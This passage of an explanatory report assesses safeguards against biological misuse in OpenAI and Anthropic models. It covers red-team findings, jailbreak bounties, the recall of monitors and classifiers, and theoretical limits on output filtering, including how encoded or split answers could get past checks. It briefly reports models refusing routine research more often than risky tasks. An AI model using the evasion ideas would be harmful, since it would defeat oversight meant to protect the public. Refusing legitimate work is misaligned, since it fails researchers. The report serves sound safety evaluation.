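OpenAI's main defence is that an ordinary user could not have developed the successful attack unnoticed, because developing it would have set off numerous flags that sent the account to enforcement and eventually led to a ban. According to OpenAI, AISI agreed that by the end of the collaboration, anyone looking for such attacks needed sophisticated techniques and would trigger many flags. This argument relies on account enforcement as the last barrier, because the monitor has already failed to stop the text.

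The argument is reasonable for someone developing an attack alone from scratch, but weaker in two other situations. A ban that comes only "eventually" may come after the attacker has what they wanted, and OpenAI doesn't say how many flags or how much time a ban would take. Someone who obtained a finished attack from another person would also avoid the flags raised by failed attempts during development. OpenAI scans conversations for misuse separately from the live blocking, so it might still catch such a user, but AISI's test could not show this because the bans were off.

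GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI had patched that product against seven attacks three weeks earlier. Either AISI had found another attack or one of the patches had failed. In its account of the collaboration, published five weeks after GPT-5's release, OpenAI described its fixes in general terms but did not say whether it had fixed this vulnerability.

CAISI also tested GPT-5's safeguards, but OpenAI reports no biology results from those tests. The only CAISI finding that OpenAI describes in detail is a pair of software flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. CAISI initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found that it could exploit them by combining them with another kind of attack. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

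### FAR.AI's partial weaknesses

CAISI's experience is a reason to take partial weaknesses seriously, and FAR.AI found mostly these. In 40 hours of testing over two weeks, it identified three weaknesses in ChatGPT agent, each of which defeated some but not all of the layers.

FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure if an attacker compromised it. FAR.AI still thought it was more robust than checking only the final answer, because the monitor could use the model's understanding of the request. It concluded that ChatGPT agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

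The warning also matters for GPT-5, because if the monitor fails, the main safeguard left to stop the text is the model's own training, which AISI defeated several times. The layers therefore provide less redundancy than their number suggests.

FAR.AI spent longer on GPT-5, testing it through the API for 80 hours in one week. It found several more partial weaknesses, including one general-purpose jailbreak that got past some of the layers. OpenAI says the jailbreak would have let FAR.AI extract some information but would in practice have triggered enforcement. FAR.AI also found a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring completely but made the output much worse. It found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers.

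When a jailbreak degrades the model's answers, the loss of quality protects against misuse, because accuracy matters so much in biology. But OpenAI counts the successful AISI attack among the jailbreaks that didn't degrade the model, so this protection doesn't always hold.

FAR.AI thought the generation monitor and the model's refusals of some kinds of input were better than in earlier systems. OpenAI was fixing some of the weaknesses and planned to continue after release.

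### What an unsuccessful search can show

FAR.AI failed to find a complete, high-quality jailbreak of GPT-5, but AISI found one. If FAR.AI had been the only outside tester, GPT-5's safeguards would have looked considerably stronger than they were.

Suppose a team with FAR.AI's skills and access would find such an attack once every *T* hours on average, at a steady rate. The probability that it finds nothing in 80 hours is *e*^(−80/*T*), which is below 5% only if *T* is less than about 27 hours. FAR.AI's result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a system that such a team could break more than about once every 27 hours on average. It doesn't rule out one that the team could break once per 40-hour week on average, since the team would still find nothing in 80 hours about one time in seven.

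A successful attack proves that the system has a vulnerability, no matter how much help the attacker had. If testers search and find nothing, they have shown only that any remaining vulnerabilities are not too easy for people like them to find. This is still true after a known vulnerability is patched, because there may be others that nobody has found.

Two teams of attackers can estimate the total number of holes in the system by comparing what they find. If one team finds *a* holes, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch.

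Suppose AISI found seven attacks on a system and another team found four, two of which AISI had also found. The estimated total would be 14 attacks. Together the teams would have found nine, leaving about five undiscovered. If AISI had also found the other team's remaining two, the estimated total would be seven, with none left to find.

This method assumes that every hole is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Even so, the estimate would be more informative than separate lists of findings. OpenAI doesn't say how many of AISI's and FAR.AI's discoveries overlapped, though it could publish the count without revealing the attack methods.

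OpenAI accepts that people may discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It considers the risk small enough because these jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may get banned, and it expects to find and fix any that become public.

### The bounties

OpenAI also pays outsiders to keep searching for jailbreaks after a model's release. Participants in its biology bounties must find a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a set, from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. The prompt therefore has to get past both the model's refusals and the monitor.

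| Model | Testing period | Questions to answer | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | Ten | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Applications from 23 April 2026, testing until 27 July | Five | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | Ongoing from July 2026 | Number not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward, but did not say whether anyone had won it.

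OpenAI selects the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties, these covered the prompts, the model's answers and any findings. This keeps a working attack from spreading, but it also prevents participants from telling the public that they found one. The announcements also don't give the number of participants or the hours they worked, so an unclaimed prize would show little about how hard the system is to break. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody was winning or because it wanted more people to apply, so the increase isn't clear evidence either.

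The rules also set a very high standard for success. A prompt that gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get answers to all ten questions in a single run only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and to all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Such a prompt might be good enough for a real attacker, who can ask a failed question again. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but it doesn't report any. The reduction from ten questions to five would also make outcomes hard to compare from year to year, even if OpenAI published them.

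The bounty may be more useful for finding gaps to fix than for measuring safety. OpenAI has a team that reproduces reported jailbreaks, confirms that the safeguards missed them and patches the gap, retraining the model if necessary. The team also looks for jailbreaks on social media and in OpenAI's own traffic. When someone reports an attack for the $50,000 reward, OpenAI can fix it before finding it in either place.

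### How the effort has changed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

AISI attributes the 40-fold increase to extra layers of monitoring, better safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks. But the comparison covers only two systems, which AISI doesn't name. For the earlier system, the experts found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas for the later one they had to invent a new attack, so part of the increase reflects whether a ready-made attack was available. If someone published the newer attack, the next person might need only minutes to break the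 later system, until the developer patched it.

Seven hours is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks an attacker would need to spend with a model. An expert who found a universal jailbreak in a day could use it for the rest of that time, unless the developer banned the account or fixed the weakness. How long the jailbreak remains usable therefore depends largely on how quickly the developer notices it in use.

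AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't establish risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

Developers did not all make the same progress. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took experts many hours. AISI also found that protection was uneven within a single category of misuse, so some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak. In data from a public competition covering many kinds of harm, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI concludes that strong safeguards come mainly from the effort developers put into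 them, so a newer, more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

No post listed on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces a newer figure for biology. CAISI's published work on this kind of testing deals with other risks. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, for example, is about the security of AI agents.

The nearest figure from 2026 is for cybersecurity. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. In its 2025 tests, AISI usually found biology harder to break than other subjects, so a biological jailbreak of GPT-5.5 might have taken longer than six hours. But the result gives no reason to think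 the effort required had risen another 40-fold.

OpenAI has since added more protection. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that watch their internal activity as they write and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems check for suspicious patterns across several conversations. These additions could reduce the reliance on a single monitor that FAR.AI warned about. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor.

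OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks extends to longer interactions. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. For those users, each failed attempt could make the next one harder, and a test with enforcement switched off might miss this effect.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert time, the unit AISI used to report its 40-fold increase, will measure difficulty less well if a program can do most of the search for jailbreaks.

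## Scoring the monitor on labelled examples

Attackers can prove that a monitor misses some dangerous text, but estimating how often it fails requires labelled examples. The developer collects texts, has people or another program label each one as dangerous or harmless, then runs the monitor on them and compares its flags with the labels. This gives the monitor's recall (the share of dangerous texts it flagged) and its precision (the share of flagged texts that were dangerous).

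Both numbers depend on which texts go into the set, and OpenAI scored its two filters on sets that have little in common.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI tested the topical classifier, the fast filter that picks out biology, on text resembling ordinary traffic. The labels were synthetic, so presumably a program rather than a person decided whether each text concerned biology. OpenAI then chose a threshold, the score above which the classifier passes a text to the monitor, to give a recall of at least 0.95. The classifier reached a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so it missed 4% of the biology texts, and about a quarter of the texts it passed on were about something else. Those extra texts use computing time but don't lead to a refusal unless the monitor also flags them.

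The recall of 0.960 depends partly on the threshold OpenAI chose. A lower threshold would have raised it, but the monitor would have run more often. The figure also covers all biology content. A detailed laboratory procedure is easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about vitamins, so the classifier may well catch more than 96% of dangerous answers in ordinary conversations. But an attacker's conversations may look very different from ordinary ones, and OpenAI reports no separate score for them.

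OpenAI made the monitor's test much harder by including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and calibrated their labels against each other. The monitor's recall was 0.838, so it missed about one dangerous text in six. Its precision was 0.647, which means the experts considered about a third of the texts it flagged to be acceptable.

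These scores are lower than the 58 out of 60 that OpenAI reported from the Gray Swan contest, but the earlier monitor would have scored zero on its own past misses, so the new one improved on at least some of them. The monitor probably scores above 83.8% on dangerous text that nobody has selected for difficulty. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the old misses to improve the monitor before testing it on them. If it did, the monitor could do worse on new attacks.

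The precision figure is harder to interpret, because OpenAI publishes neither the size of the set nor the share of dangerous texts in it. If half of the texts were dangerous, a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 would mean that the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If a fifth were dangerous, it would have flagged about 11%. Either rate would be intolerable for ordinary biology questions, but the texts in this set were borderline cases.

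OpenAI reported these same scores for GPT-5 without retesting the filters, so the scores don't show how well the monitor classifies GPT-5's writing. This could matter because GPT-5 tends to answer borderline questions in general terms instead of refusing, which may put more of its answers near the line between low-risk and high-risk biology.

### Multiplying the layers

OpenAI's refusal tests leave out the filters and use two sets of prompts. Experts wrote the first while attacking ChatGPT agent. The second resembles real traffic, but OpenAI filtered it heavily to leave mostly dual-use and weapons questions.

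| Model | Safe replies to the experts' prompts | Safe replies to the traffic-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5, small reasoning version | 93.6% | 96.8% |

GPT-5 did better than ChatGPT agent on the experts' prompts and slightly worse on the others. It may have done better partly because the experts were trying to break a different model.

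OpenAI relies on its other safeguards for the 7.9% of the experts' prompts that GPT-5 failed, and it is tempting to calculate how many of those would still get through. Dangerous text gets through if the topical classifier misses it, or if the classifier passes it on and the monitor misses it. The two filters together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous text, which gives

0.079 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.015.

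On this estimate, about 1.5% of the experts' prompts, or one in 65, would get an unsafe answer past every layer.

OpenAI doesn't publish this figure, and it is unreliable because the three numbers behind it come from different sets of texts: the experts' prompts, ordinary traffic, and a collection of unusually hard cases. The calculation requires the filters' recall on the unsafe answers that GPT-5 gave to the experts' prompts. OpenAI has both the answers and the filters, so it could measure that recall and publish it. The 7.9% also counts every answer that broke the policy, whether or not it was of practical use.

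Multiplying also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of the prompts uses a style of attack that confuses both the model and the filters. On those prompts the model gives an unsafe answer half the time and the filters miss 80% of unsafe answers. To keep the overall averages at 7.9% and 19.6%, the model must fail on 3.2% of the remaining prompts and the filters must miss 12.8%. The share that gets through is then

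0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.032 × 0.128 ≈ 0.044.

That is nearly three times the first estimate, although no layer's average score has changed. The published averages are compatible with anything from 0%, if the filters catch every unsafe answer that GPT-5 actually wrote, to 7.9%, if they miss every one.

### Trying again

A fixed set also doesn't show how an attacker would respond to a block. OpenAI had run into this problem with o3 earlier in 2025. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that testers flagged 309 unsafe conversations about biological risk after roughly a thousand hours of work. The company simulated its reasoning monitor's response to these conversations and found that it would have missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

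The drop from 98.7% to the later 83.8% probably reflects harder examples rather than a worse monitor. The 309 conversations were whatever the testers had managed to produce, while OpenAI chose the later examples for their difficulty. The four conversations that the first monitor missed are the kind of text that belongs in the second set.

Even a recall of 98.7% leaves a good chance for someone persistent. If the model writes 50 dangerous answers and the monitor catches each with an independent probability of 0.987, the probability that at least one gets through is

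1 − 0.987⁵⁰ ≈ 0.48.

With a recall of 83.8%, four answers would give the attacker an even chance. The 48% is uncertain, because four misses in 309 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.35% to 3.3%. Over 50 tries, the attacker's chance could therefore be anywhere from about one in six to four in five.

The tries are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who sends nearly the same request 50 times will probably get nearly the same verdict each time and so do worse than the formula predicts, while one who learns from each block could do much better. OpenAI says its simulation didn't cover attackers who change strategy after a block, and that it relies on additional human monitoring for them.

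An attacker who keeps retrying also accumulates blocks. On average, an attacker would hit about 76 blocks before the first dangerous answer got through at a recall of 98.7%, but only about five at 83.8%. A small increase in recall therefore gives account enforcement much more time to act.

### When almost every user is harmless

Reviewers can use that time only if they can find the attacker among the false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Even if the monitor caught all 100 dangerous conversations in a million, it would also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so reviewers would read about 100 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one.

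In general, if a fraction π of conversations is dangerous, and the monitor has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Precision falls as π falls, even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI's precision of 0.647 therefore applies only to a set with the same mix of texts as its test set, and precision on real traffic could be far lower.

OpenAI's topical classifier can reduce the number of false alarms by limiting which conversations the monitor reads. If 2% of the million conversations concern biology, and these include all 100 dangerous ones, a monitor that reads only those conversations would raise about 199 false alarms at the same 1% rate. About a third of its flags would then be real. But harmless conversations about biology resemble dangerous ones more than conversations about recipes do, so the false-alarm rate would probably rise.

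Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lowers its recall. Reducing both false alarms and missed detections requires a better monitor, and Anthropic has published the most detailed account of an attempt to build one.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from written rules. The rules, called a "constitution", list in ordinary language the kinds of content that the filters should block and allow. Anthropic gave the list to a helpful-only model, which wrote questions covering each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then rephrased and translated the examples and added known and newly generated jailbreaks. Anthropic used these examples and a large stock of harmless text to train one classifier for what users send and another for what the model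 writes.

Because the rules are in plain language, Anthropic can cover a new danger by rewriting them and generating new examples. But a gap in the rules is likely to carry over into the training, as with OpenAI's classification of content.

After each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This is hard to learn because each training example has a single label for the whole text, and harmful answers often open with harmless sentences. During training, Anthropic gradually switched from judging the classifier on its estimate at each token to judging it on its highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

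Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Nine reports contained such answers to more than six questions. When the graders required full detail, no report had answers to more than five.

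Participants got an answer to the hardest of the ten questions in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of questions could have made the prototype look much stronger or weaker. The scores also overstated how useful many of the high-scoring answers were, because participants had mostly learned to exploit the automatic grading, which rewarded long answers full of loosely relevant detail.

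One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a bug in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. In a labelled test of the classifier alone, those answers would have counted as successes for the defence, because the classifier had flagged them correctly.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company would accept. Anthropic then trained classifiers that were cheaper to run, using a new list of rules about chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, these increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The guarded system refused more than 95% of attacks of kinds that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, these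 attacks came from a fixed set, and the people who had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype did not attack the newer version in the study.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer adds, by running the same sample of the participants' prompts through systems with more and more protection:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
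| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

This is a better method than multiplying separate scores, because every layer is tested on the same prompts and the result reflects any overlap between their failures. The participants had altered many of the questions so heavily that even the unprotected model rarely gave a useful answer, which is probably why the first figure is so low. The model's own safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. However, the 0.5% comes from rerunning old prompts, and a person whose prompt failed would have written another.

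### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and let the public try to make it answer eight questions in order (The Decoder, 2025). In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, describes the goal as a universal jailbreak.

The system held for five days. According to a web summary of the project, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. Four of them got past all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a true universal jailbreak. A month earlier, Anthropic could say that thousands of hours of attacks had produced none. The challenge shows that such a claim can quickly stop being true when more people attack the system, although holding for five days against 339 people is still a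 respectable result.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were worthless and the steps independent, someone who needed help with ten steps would get detailed answers for all of them only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Willison's objection is much stronger for an expert who lacks only one step. That person would have a 60% chance of getting it, but the attack would count as a failure in the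 contest.

According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic opened a further bug bounty on 22 May 2025, for the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also seeks universal jailbreaks of its released systems through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later attackers found weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. One cause was that the output classifier read the answer without the request, and an answer can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's new "exchange classifier" reads both together and keeps checking as the model writes.

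The exchange classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic reduced the cost by adding a cheap first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. OpenAI's topical classifier saves money in a similar way, but it detects biology content, whereas Anthropic's first stage detects signs of harm.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This adds little computation because the model has already produced the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages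 its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't stop an answer. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Anthropic paid participants to attack each version, using eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

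| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the first generation in this comparison cost about as much as the 2025 version, the final one would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic measured a very low refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers running in the background.

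The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final version were no better than the first generation, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the first generation's rate and harder to attribute to chance. But the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds.

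Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, averaging more than 100 attempts an hour. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants hadn't found one for the two-stage version either. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result for the final version therefore doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

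The study also looked at whether different filters make the same mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, which partly duplicate each other when they read the same text and have had the same training. OpenAI has published no comparable measurement for GPT-5's model and monitor.

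Most refusals can be wrong even when the refusal rate is only 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the earlier example, at least four-fifths of the refusals would block harmless exchanges. These errors probably wouldn't be random, since the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Tests on biology

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from Anthropic, found that probes often depend on a few high-scoring tokens, so a sensitive biological term can cause these false alarms in innocent conversations. Adding more harmless biology to the training data hadn't solved the problem. The researchers instead trained the probe to average its scores for the eight most suspicious stretches of an exchange, so that one alarming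 phrase would not be enough to trigger it.

In the main comparison, at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier ones. The older probe had already looked excellent on a more familiar measure, with a 97.40% probability of scoring a random harmful exchange higher than a random harmless one. That measure averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would block too many people to be usable. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is 20 times Anthropic's total refusal rate on real traffic, so a probe that does well at 1% might still miss many harmful exchanges at the threshold a company would choose.

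The biology software company LatchBio tested complete products with a benchmark called BiosecBench-Refusal, which mixes routine research tasks with tasks that hide a biosecurity risk. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that API models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the risky ones. If that result holds up, the refusals are worse than random at picking out risky requests of this kind. LatchBio couldn't tell whether the model or a filter had refused a request, because API users see only that it failed.

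LatchBio tested six openly available safety classifiers on their own, using 33 risky tasks and 40 routine ones from the benchmark. Llama Guard 4 caught the most risky tasks, 25 of the 33, but it also flagged 22 of the 40 routine ones. Its precision was therefore 53%, compared with 45% for flagging every task. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the risky ones.

Some correct verdicts had little to do with biology. Over repeated runs, Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and three times to risky tasks. Among routine tasks, the classifiers most often refused those that mentioned a recognisable disease or hazard, such as malaria or *Salmonella*.

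OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-safeguard is the closest of the six to the generation monitor, because it reasons in text about a written policy before giving a verdict. It caught eight of the 33 risky tasks and refused 11 of the 40 routine ones. Its reasoning usually mentioned dual use, but in 84% of its runs on risky tasks it still concluded that the request was legitimate.

The generation monitor could still perform much better than this. LatchBio wrote its own short policy for the test, while OpenAI developed a detailed content classification with specialists. The six classifiers were also given only the request and its data files, and a filter that checks the answer has more information to use. With only 33 risky tasks, even Llama Guard 4's 76% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 89%.

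## What theory says an output check can guarantee

A monitor's score on labelled examples is an average over texts that somebody chose, so even a perfect score would not rule out some other text getting past it. Several computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no check on a model's output can catch everything dangerous. Developers accept that their monitors make mistakes, but argue that getting past the safeguards takes so much time and attracts so much attention that an attacker would probably fail.

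### Judging what a text means

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of checking a text. A syntactic check looks for fixed patterns, such as words on a list. A semantic check judges what the text means or what someone could do with it. OpenAI's generation monitor is a semantic check, because the danger of a biology answer depends on how it could be used rather than on which words it contains.

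The first result is Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Harmfulness is a property of a program's behaviour, so no check can be right about every program that a model might write. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also matters more for malware than for biology, since most of what a biology monitor checks is ordinary prose.

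The second result covers texts of limited length on any subject. It rests on three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, so is any re-expression of it that the reader can turn back into the original.
- The model can re-express its answer in any reversible way that the user asks for.
- The checker sees only the output and doesn't know which re-expressions the reader can reverse.

Under these assumptions, the checker must either forbid every text or allow every text. Suppose it forbids one text. For any other text, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into it, and the reader might know that rule. The other text could therefore be the forbidden one in another form, so the checker has to forbid it too.

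Two friends planning a surprise party might agree that "It looks like rain" means "Come at eight". Someone who reads only the message can't tell whether it is about the weather. But the friends already knew what they wanted to say when they agreed on the signal. The theorem allows any rule for encoding a message, including rules that nobody could write down without already having the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a real attacker would need a rule that works without having that text, and that models don't always follow complicated instructions correctly.

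A third argument applies to syntactic checks as well. Any long text can be split into shorter pieces, each of which a checker might reasonably permit. If the pieces come from separate conversations, the checker cannot determine what the user will make of them. But the user has to know how they fit together. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters. Every checker must permit these, but they reveal nothing because only someone who already knew the text could put them in order. The argument therefore seems to apply more to an expert who lacks a few details than to a novice who lacks the overall plan, unless the model also supplies the plan.

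### Leakage across permitted answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns this last argument into a measurement. It measures how much closer a whole set of answers brings someone to a forbidden conclusion, rather than checking whether each answer is permitted.

Suppose a clerk refuses to reveal the four-digit code of a lock but will answer harmless-sounding yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it is even. A well-chosen question rules out about half of the remaining codes. Fourteen answers are always enough to identify the code, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 possible codes, yet no single answer contains it.

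Let *p* be the probability that someone assigned to the correct code before hearing the answers, and *q* the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*q* × log₂(*q* / *p*),

measured in bits. The full definition adds this up over all the forbidden conclusions and averages over the replies that the model might give. If the clerk reveals the code one digit at a time, the leakage grows as follows:

| Digits known | Chance of guessing the code | Total leakage (bits) |
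|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Certain | 13.3 |

In ordinary information theory, every digit would count as 3.3 bits. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the bits by the final probability because they care about how close the person is to being right. On their measure, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases.

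The clerk revealed exactly one digit each time, but the last digit accounts for more than nine-tenths of the leakage. The same answer can be almost worthless to one person and decisive for another, depending on what they already know. A monitor that reads a single conversation usually can't distinguish between these two people.

One theorem in the paper bounds the total leakage from several answers. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer below ε for every attacker the developer wants to stop. The leakage from *k* answers is then at most *k*ε, plus a correction for how much the answers depend on each other. The correction is zero when every answer follows from one fixed truth, as with the lock.

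The phrase "every attacker" matters because the same answer can tell one attacker much more than another. The first digit gives a beginner only 0.003 bits, so it seems safe for the clerk to reveal. It gives 3.3 bits to someone who already has the other three digits. Only the second figure sets a valid limit for the lock, since four answers at 3.3 bits each come to 13.3 bits, which is the whole code. A developer who assessed each answer by what it would tell a novice would badly underestimate the total.

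Keeping the total leak low over many answers can mean withholding most of them. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple safeguard that sometimes gives the real answer and otherwise returns a blank. If an answer could leak at most *m* bits, the safeguard may give it with probability at most ε/*m*, where ε is the limit per answer in bits. Suppose that each question about the lock can reveal at most one digit (about 3.3 bits), and that the owner will tolerate a total leak of 1 bit over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01 bits, and the clerk may answer only about 0.3% of questions about the lock, whether or not the person asking is honest.

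A more discriminating safeguard could do better, but another theorem limits all safeguards of this type. The amount an honest user can learn from an answer is at most ε plus two other terms. One depends on how much the user's question differs from the forbidden ones, and the other on how far the answer leads an attacker towards permitted conclusions. Someone asking about bread loses nothing, but a vaccine researcher whose question is nearly the same as a forbidden one may learn little more than ε. Strict safety therefore mostly restricts people doing high-risk dual-use research.

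GPT-5's training gives up some of this safety for usefulness, because a general answer to a doubtful question may leak a little information where a blank answer would leak none. OpenAI reports that the new training made the model much more helpful and its remaining failures less severe, but it compared answers one at a time.

Nobody can yet calculate ε for a biology answer. The lock has a known number of codes, and anyone who has the code can open it, but a weapons project has no such list of possibilities, and much of it depends on practical skill that a text may not convey. Privacy researchers faced a similar problem when data holders removed names from records and others could still identify people by combining the remaining details. Their solution, differential privacy, adds noise to limit what published data can reveal about any one person. This works because the data holder controls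 the data and can calculate the limit, whereas an AI developer doesn't know what its users have already learned elsewhere.

### Filters weaker than the model

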